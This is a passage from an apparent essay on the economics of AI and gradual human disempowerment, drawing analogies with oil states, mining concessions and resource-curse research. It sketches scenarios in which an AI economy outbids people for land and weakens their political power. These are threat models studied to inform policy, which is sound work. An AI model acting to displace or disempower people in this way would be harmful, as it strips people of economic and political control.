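The history of oil only partly supports the theory, since oil seems to have kept autocrats in power more than it has destroyed democracies. Some autocrats have also spent the money well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

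Fear of revolt may explain part of the difference. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compared welfare provision in oil-rich and oil-poor states over long periods. They found that threats to the regime led to more welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government. By that reasoning, the separatist revolt around the Panguna mine would not have made the government more generous.

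Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives people welfare out of fear can take it away later, and that AI surveillance and cheap military drones could make revolt hopeless. If Eibl and Hertog are right that fear makes oil-rich rulers generous, this is a serious worry, because a ruler protected by machines would have little to fear.

### How people could lose land at market prices

People might lose power even if no ruler turned against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. If AI replaced workers and then made more of the spending decisions, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. The companies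 that gained from this could use their money to influence the government and public opinion, so as people lost economic power, their political power would weaken too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

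In a simple invented example, people earn 99 a year and their income stays the same, while an AI economy starts by earning 1 and doubles its income every year. Both spend the same fraction of their income on land, so each ends up with land in proportion to its income. People hold 44 percent of the land after seven years and 9 percent after ten. Every sale may be voluntary, and the sellers may be delighted with the price, but people who rent their homes or buy their food would have to pay more. In Thompson's model, an AI may spare people because they produce something it wants, but here they only compete with it for land.

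Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In these accounts, each change makes the next one worse, but real societies also respond with protests, new laws and open conflict. People might even act before the most powerful AI arrives, because they expect it.

The history of concessions mostly supports Jedlička on this point. Iranians and Mexicans took back their oil, and a few hundred angry people can stop a mine. But such resistance worked because the companies needed something from the people resisting, such as labour, safe access or a government's consent. An owner with robots might have kept the Panguna mine running. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed while AI still needed people.

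### Taxes, democratic institutions and broad ownership

The obvious remedy is for governments to tax the AI economy and share out the money. The AI economy could easily afford this. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods it provided to people. After ten years, it would be 64 times its original size.

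A rival that reinvested everything and doubled every year would have grown 1,024-fold over the same ten years, assuming neither country ran short of land or energy. It would be 16 times as large as the generous country if both had started at the same size. Since industrial strength supports military strength, a government might fear that generosity would leave its country defenceless. Drago and Laine make this argument about a basic income funded by taxing AI companies. An agreement between rivals to set the same tax would help, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

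Taxation also changes who depends on whom. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on government payments would have less influence over the state than people whose work pays for it, and that the state would have more power over them. If the state later stopped serving them, they would also have lost their economic protection.

Money alone would not protect people's land either. In the land example, if a permanent 10 percent tax on the AI's income went to people, they would hold about 18 percent of the land after ten years, compared with 9 percent without the tax. Their share would eventually fall to about 10 percent. They would be immensely rich in anything the AI could make more of, but it could not make more land. A legal limit on the size of the zones would protect land more directly, if people could still enforce it.

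Good institutions can make a large difference. Norway already had them when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good government spared Norway the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could build such institutions quickly. Even existing democracies might weaken theirs under pressure from rivals. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which governments create a separate legal regime for AI companies to speed up development. The companies then absorb much of the energy and transport industries into a parallel economy, and their owners no longer need the rest of the population. D'Arcy's exemption from Iranian taxes and customs was a much smaller privilege. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends stronger competition policy and changes to political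 institutions.

Broad ownership would give people an income from AI that doesn't depend on a yearly government decision. Drago and Laine favour AI that increases what individual workers can do and, later, AI systems that answer directly to individual users. This would spread power as well as income, so it is probably a better safeguard than a basic income alone. But property rights depend on courts and police to enforce them. Anglo-Iranian's contract still had decades to run when Iran nationalised its oil. People who owned shares in an AI economy could likewise have a valid title and no way to make the stronger party honour it.
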